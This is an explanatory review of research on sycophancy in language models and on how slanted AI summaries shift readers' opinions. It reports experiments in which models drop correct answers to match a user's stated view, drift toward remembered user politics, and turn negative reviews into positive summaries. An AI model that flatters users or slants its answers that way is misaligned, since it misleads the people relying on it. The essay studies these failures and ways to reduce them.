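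In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) came close to holding the sources fixed while varying the user. They took 770 claims from two official assessments of climate change in the United States and asked 19 small, openly available models how much confidence the evidence justified, from low to very high. The right answer was the assessment's own rating. In some conditions, the user pushed for a rating at the far end of the scale by stating a personal belief, making a sceptical challenge, or citing other researchers.

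With only the claim to go on, Mistral 7B was right 52.9% of the time when the user expressed no view. When the user cited researchers who disagreed, this fell to 4.3%. The table shows how often three models were right under that same pressure as the researchers added more of the assessment:

| Material supplied | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
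| Plus a description of the evidence | 38.1% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Plus gaps in the research | 35.8% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| Plus the authors' explanation of their confidence | 58.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

Adding evidence and then research gaps made Gemma and Llama do worse. A model may use a list of uncertainties to justify agreeing with the user. The council's documents could have a similar effect if they noted that nobody had timed the drive but included no overall judgement from the ambulance service. The last addition helped all three models, unsurprisingly, since it describes the authors' confidence in words. Even so, Gemma and Llama were wrong about half the time.

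The pressure was stronger than a shopkeeper's passing remark, because the published examples end with the instruction "Please rate it accordingly". A model that complied was partly doing what the user had asked. Apparent resistance to pressure can also be misleading. Google's tiny Gemma 3 270M was right 54.2% of the time with or without pressure, but always answering "high" would have scored 53.9%, so the model may have ignored most of the prompt.

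Little direct evidence exists about sycophancy in written summaries. Koneru and colleagues measured ratings, and most other tests use questions with a known answer. Neither shows whether a model would give opponents of the street closure more space because the reader was one of them. Tests of feedback on writing come somewhat closer, because the text stays the same while the user's stated opinion of it changes. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that models commented more favourably on a text when users said they liked it, and less favourably when users said they disliked it. Those models are long out of date, and commenting on one text is a different task from summarising 100.

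Recommendations raise the same problem as summaries when the user hints at a preference. If the council officer says "We're leaning towards the cheapest gate", the officer may have a tight budget, which should affect the advice, or only a first impression, which shouldn't. A researcher could remove this ambiguity by having the officer mention one of four equally suitable gates at random. A system that ignored the hint would recommend that gate 25% of the time. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the user also favoured one of several options, but the questions had right answers, which a choice between gates may not have.

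### Systems that remember past conversations

A system can lean towards an opinion it remembers from an earlier conversation, even if the user doesn't mention it again. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then generated new answers with and without this history. In personal advice, giving the model a short profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

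They also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain political topics, which is closer to summarising. The students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views on a four-point scale. Explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer them. Ratings then rose by between about a quarter and half a point more than when the model could not. According to the students' own ratings, Claude's inferences about their politics were roughly accurate for 45% of them, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%.

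This suggests an explanation can drift without any request from the user. The evidence is limited, since there were only 38 students and the models had no fixed set of sources. Some of the drift could be useful personalisation, such as explaining a policy through the issues a student cares about. The ratings don't show whether the explanations left out facts or arguments the student would have disliked.

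Memory software can make the problem worse by storing what the user said without the reply. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, created conversations in which a user expressed a plausible mistake, then put a related question to a model. They compared giving it the whole conversation with giving it notes from three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. For GPT-5.2, the table shows how often an answer that was right with no history changed to the user's mistake:

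| Questions | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Moral judgement | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The questions came from a collection that excluded controversial principles, so the models were abandoning judgements that most people share. A model might still treat a stored note about the user's values as a request to apply them, which would explain why the effect was so much smaller in science.

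The notes strongly influenced models in both directions. Notes that recorded a correct belief led models to correct between 72% and 87% of their mistaken moral judgements. The user's last statement also mattered. If the assistant had objected to the mistake and the user had accepted the correction, the rate for Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. An objection from the assistant alone made almost no difference with Mem0, but it reduced the rate for Zep from 24.8% to 15.7%.

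A stored note about the shopkeeper might read "User believes the closure will delay ambulances", without recording that the assistant had mentioned the ambulance service's disagreement. Bensal and colleagues report that keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

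### Reducing sycophancy

Telling a model not to defer to the user is the easiest remedy, but it can make the model reject suggestions it should accept. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models accepted the same suggestion from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were correct, so accepting one was sometimes an improvement. Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

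Instructions against sycophancy had a similar drawback, because they reduced agreement with trustworthy sources as well as with users. Across the four models, the two declines had a correlation of 0.87. In openly available models, the researchers also switched off a small set of internal connections that supported sycophancy, and this too made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A low sycophancy score is therefore incomplete evidence of good judgement, and an evaluation should also include cases where the user is right and gives a good reason.

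Training can target the user's influence more precisely. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on answers consistent with its own estimates under Bayes' rule. The extra effect of a user's opinion over a third person's fell from 1.163 to 0.120 in log odds. The total effect of adding the user's opinion fell much less, from 1.161 to 0.776, because the trained model gave third persons' opinions more weight. When the researchers asked for each estimate five times instead of once, training raised the total effect from 0.505 to 0.774. Training mostly made the model treat users and third persons alike, and its answers still changed substantially when either expressed an opinion.

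Removing the user's claim works better than asking a model to ignore it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), simulated users repeatedly argued for a wrong answer and then withdrew the pressure. The experiment tested seven small open models on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. A retraction, a stronger instruction or a request to check the answer restored the model's original behaviour in only two or three of them. Deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all 14, and replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored it in 11.

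This seems to conflict with the finding that a user's retraction greatly reduced sycophancy in memory systems. But Shnaidman used weaker models and a stricter standard, counting a model as recovered only if both its accuracy and its probabilities had nearly returned to their original values. Memory software may also drop a claim that the user has taken back, while in an ordinary conversation the claim stays in the transcript.

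Reliable evidence can help even when the earlier conversation remains. When Shnaidman added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the share of answers that followed the user's mistake fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. That evidence came from the test's own answer key, so it was always correct and relevant. Search results are rarely that good, and the models Koneru and colleagues tested often deferred to the user even when given the evidence.

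Developers have also written rules against sycophancy. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to change their position merely to agree with the user, and Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution to avoid sycophancy and to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome. Such rules need training and testing to back them up. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model, and to add more safeguards for honesty.

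Users can partly protect themselves by asking their question before they give an opinion. Fanous and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues, found that models agreed more often when users stated a view in the first message than when they objected to an answer later. The shopkeeper could open a new conversation with memory turned off, paste in the 100 comments and ask only what residents said. Asking twice more, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, would show whether the summary's balance changes with the asker's stated position.

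## What synthesised answers do to readers and to public opinion

A slanted summary matters only if it changes what someone thinks or does. Experiments suggest that many readers' opinions do shift towards the view a slanted summary favours, usually by a modest amount. But a reader can also ignore the summary. The shopkeeper, for example, might remember a hall full of supporters and disregard a summary saying that most residents oppose the closure. There is much less evidence on whether millions of such answers bring people's opinions together or push them apart.

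### One-sided summaries of balanced results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About a fifth saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each summary from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

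Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far the summaries moved the average answer in their own direction, compared with no summary:

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, such as harmful or beneficial | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intended behaviour, such as drinking raw milk | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| View of a related policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

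Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. But the shifts went in opposite directions depending on the summary, so people who saw the same twelve results ended up 0.77 points apart on average.

The summaries added no information to the page, so the shift came from selection and emphasis. But the slant was extreme, since one side had a third of the results and the whole summary, an amplification ratio of 3. The experiment doesn't show how much effect to expect from a milder slant, such as the ratio of 1.33 for supporters in the street example.

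It also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Participants typically finished the study in under five minutes. They had not chosen the question, and they could not click on the results, which had invented web addresses. Someone who searches for raw milk because a child is ill might read more carefully. But benefits summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and people often search for things they know little about.

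### Summaries that improve a bad review

For *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for the originals. News reports have repeated this as people being 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

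The summaries were atypical because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes in framing, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* In a reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explained that the models had wrongly turned neutral or negative originals into positive summaries. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries. The experiment therefore shows that a misleadingly positive summary can sell a product, which is less surprising than the headline.

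To find out how often summaries change the tone, the researchers had six models summarise 1,000 electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled every original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed in 26.4% of cases, or 22% for the reviews alone. Some of these differences are probably labelling errors, since GPT-4o-mini's labels matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary of that review were unrelated, it would give different labels to about 15% of pairs whose tone had not changed. The actual rate should be lower, because the two texts describe the same experience and the errors are probably related.

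An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the changes for four of the models. Only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Positive reviews became neutral more often, in 6% to 7% of cases with three models and 21% with Microsoft's Phi-3. If 4% of summaries raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be 1.3 points. The toned-down positive reviews could cancel that out, so AI summaries might not increase sales overall.

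A reviewer of the paper objected that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarisers, who also choose what to emphasise. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models on a scale that human summarisers could not match, so the models' changes should be judged by whether they are acceptable. That answer is reasonable for a shop deciding whether to show AI summaries, but it doesn't show whether the changes come from using a model or from summarising itself.

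### Leading questions and flattering answers

In those experiments, the researchers chose what people read, but in ordinary use people's questions affect the answer. An early study suggests that chatbots encourage more one-sided questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a disputed topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search tool and others used a chatbot. Both tools drew on the same 47 documents, roughly balanced between the two sides.

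The researchers' measure of confirmatory queries, which favour what the participant already believes, averaged 1.5% with conventional search and 15% to 16% with the chatbot. Adding links to the chatbot's sources made no difference. One possible reason for the higher chatbot figure is that people type keywords into a search box but full questions into a chat, and a full question leaves more room for an opinion.

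Participants' attitudes did not change significantly, and the chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than the others. Everyone then rated two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used conventional search agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one, but the gap among chatbot users was 1.8 to 1.9 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers slanted the chatbot towards or against each participant's view. Confirmatory queries rose to 43% when it agreed with the participant, compared with 16% for the neutral version. Disagreement did not significantly reduce them. People noticed a slant against them more readily than one in their favour. Those whose chatbot agreed with them did not rate it as significantly more biased than others rated the neutral version. The study used an early version of GPT-4 and few participants,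 so its numbers may not apply to current products.

A chatbot that agrees with users may both give them information that supports their view and flatter them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested these separately with ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants received information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

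"Sycophantic" in that experiment refers only to tone. The result suggests that a summary would do more to change minds by selecting facts to suit the user than by flattery alone.

The experiments had conflicting results about who is most at risk. In an experiment on ranked-choice voting, trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted information, but Xu and colleagues found that summaries had more influence on people who trusted AI. In the voting experiment, people who held "machine heuristic" beliefs (roughly, that machines are more objective than people) were more susceptible. General trust in AI and a belief in machines' objectivity may have different effects.

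### The case for convergence

In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence away from experts and that language models are shifting it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his description of language models as "a technocratising force". Williams builds on *Pro-social media*, by Dylan Matthews, which distinguishes technologies that make people's pictures of the world more alike from those that make them less alike. Matthews puts language models in the first group and social media in the second, because social media can show neighbours contradictory versions of events.

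The combined argument has four premises:

1. Social media exposed voters to views that experts and established institutions reject, and made it easier to organise around those views.
2. Chatbots' answers lean towards expert opinion, partly because companies have a commercial reason to make them accurate.
3. Different people get much the same account from them.
4. Chatbots can persuade people whom human experts can't, because they answer each person's particular question quickly and politely.

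If all four hold, and people increasingly ask chatbots about public affairs, public opinion should move towards expert opinion. The Ukrainian site Hvylya reports that Williams compares this with the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed over a century ago. These would have gathered facts by scientific methods and explained them to citizens and officials.

The first premise matters less than the others because chatbots could move public opinion towards expert views whatever effect social media had. The size of the change depends on what people would otherwise have read.

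The evidence is mixed on which sources shape AI answers. AI search relies heavily on Wikipedia, but a single misleading page can lead research agents astray. Different models often give similar answers to the same request, but people send different requests, and chatbots that remember a user's politics can adjust their explanations to match.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) offers some support for the fourth premise. People who used a model with a partisan bias were more likely to adopt its position, even when that position opposed their own party's. However, the researchers had chosen the bias, just as Xu and colleagues chose to have GPT-4o promote the benefits of raw milk. If a chatbot can move people towards whatever it tells them, it will move them towards expert opinion only while its answers agree with the experts.

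The potential audience is large. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. It also cites an estimate that people spend 2.9% of their online time using language models. According to Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis highly speculative and says it rests largely on his own experience with chatbots.

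### A test with simulated users

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to put numbers on the idea later that month. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes and criticises the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users, gave half of them political views taken from survey data, and had them discuss political subjects with well-known chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as

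new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

and concluded that chatbots would nudge people away from extremes and towards moderate positions closer to those of experts.

Suppose that opinions run from −10 to 10, and that two users start at −8 and 8, which is 16 points apart. The formula gives these results for different kinds of chatbot:

| Chatbot's replies to the two users | New opinions | Distance apart |
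|---|---|---|
| 0 to both | −6.4 and 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 9 to both | −4.6 and 8.2 | 12.8 |
| −4 and 4 | −7.2 and 7.2 | 14.4 |
| −8 and 8 | −8 and 8 | 16.0 |
| −10 and 10 | −8.4 and 8.4 | 16.8 |

Under the formula, any chatbot that gives both users the same reply brings them exactly 20% closer, even if that reply is extreme. The test can measure only where the replies lie and how much they vary with the user.

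Rosen-Birch's main objection is to the 20%. Burn-Murdoch justified it by citing a December 2025 study in *Science*, but that study tested models tasked with persuading people in an extended conversation. It gives no reason to expect the same shift from an ordinary answer. This objection is more about the size of the effect than its direction. With a weight of 2% and replies of 0, the two users would still move closer, from 16 points apart to 15.7.

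The direction could change if people gave some replies more weight than others. Someone at 8 might accept a reply of 10 and dismiss a reply of 0. A chatbot that gave them both replies on different days would then push them towards 10, even though its average reply was more moderate than their own view. Fixed weights rule this out, and simulated users can't show whether real people behave that way.

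Rosen-Birch also objects that persuading a language model is different from persuading a person, especially as models tend to be agreeable. But Burn-Murdoch says he used the simulated users' first opinions and never measured whether the conversation had persuaded them. Their agreeableness therefore matters less than whether they wrote like real people. A model told to play an angry voter may ask a neat, neutral question, which would give the chatbot less of an opinion to agree with.

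His third objection is that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy. Giving half of the simulated users political views did partly test for it, because the chatbots then had something to agree with. The table shows how strong sycophancy would have to be to change the result. A chatbot that moves halfway towards each user's opinion, replying −4 and 4, still brings them closer together. One that repeats their opinions leaves them where they were, and only one that gives more extreme opinions than theirs drives them apart. But if a halfway reply replaced a newspaper article that would have given both users the same neutral account, it could still leave them further apart than the article would have.

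A population could also become more moderate on average while a few of its members became much more extreme. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts Burn-Murdoch's article with reports of "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions. These cases don't refute a claim about the average user.

Burn-Murdoch's comparison with social media has drawn separate criticism. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) argues that he gives no evidence that social media is populist, but Language Log notes that his article does present some survey data. Even if the critics are right about social media, the results for chatbots could still be correct.

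### When dissent is worth keeping

Convergence would be welcome if it meant that fewer people believed vaccines cause autism, but less so if the experts were wrong, as Williams accepts they often are. He also accepts that convergence could reduce the variety of ideas.

The danger is greatest when a few people know something that is missing from most sources. Suppose all 100 residents ask a chatbot about the street closure before they write to the council. It tells them, correctly, that such schemes usually have little effect on ambulances. The paramedic knows that this particular street is the only way round a low bridge. But some of the other nine who were worried may now decide they were mistaken and leave ambulances out of their letters. The council officer would receive fewer warnings, and the other residents would seem to agree partly because they had all read the same answer.

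A defender of convergence could reply that a good chatbot would also help the paramedic explain the problem and find the height of the bridge. That seems possible, especially if the chatbot says what its general answer leaves out. But the paramedic would have to challenge the first answer, and the comments of people who gave up would still be missing.

### What a field study would need to measure

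Experiments with one exposure can't settle whether AI answers cause convergence or fragmentation. Nor can a survey that reports only average opinion. Suppose that two people start at 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the evidence supports a position of 7:

| What happens | New opinions | Average | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 and 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Both move towards the evidence | 4 and 7.5 | 5.75 | 3.5 |
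| Both move towards the middle | 3 and 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Each moves further out | 1 and 9 | 5 | 8 |

The average is the same in three of the four cases. A study would need to follow the same individuals and measure both how far apart their views are and how far each view is from what the evidence supports. Evidence alone can't settle questions of value, so only the first measure would apply to them.

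Researchers would also have to assign access to AI answers at random, because people who choose to use chatbots differ from those who don't. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension, which hid Google's AI Overviews from one group, shows that this is practical. Researchers could run a similar experiment for several months and ask participants for their opinions at the start, at the end and some time later. They would need to save participants' questions to the chatbot and its answers as well. Otherwise, if opinions moved apart, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had agreed with each user or users had ignored the answers they disliked. A record of what both groups read elsewhere would show what the AI answers had replaced.

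The most closely related field experiments measured behaviour rather than opinions. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks, and Lee and colleagues recorded what *Washington Post* readers chose to read. Clicking on or reading something does not necessarily change a person's views.

A large study might also find very little change. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, since most people follow little political news and lasting changes in opinion are hard to produce on a large scale. The small, immediate shifts in Xu and colleagues' experiment fit that prediction. A study testing it would need enough participants to detect a small average effect, and even more to detect large changes in a few people.

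AI could also affect people who never use it, by changing what others write. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics even when told to preserve their meaning. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with simulated social media that summaries improved the quality of users' comments but reduced participation. A study that randomly assigned individuals to receive AI answers would miss part of these effects, because both groups would read the altered posts. Assigning whole towns or online communities would capture more of them but would need many more participants.
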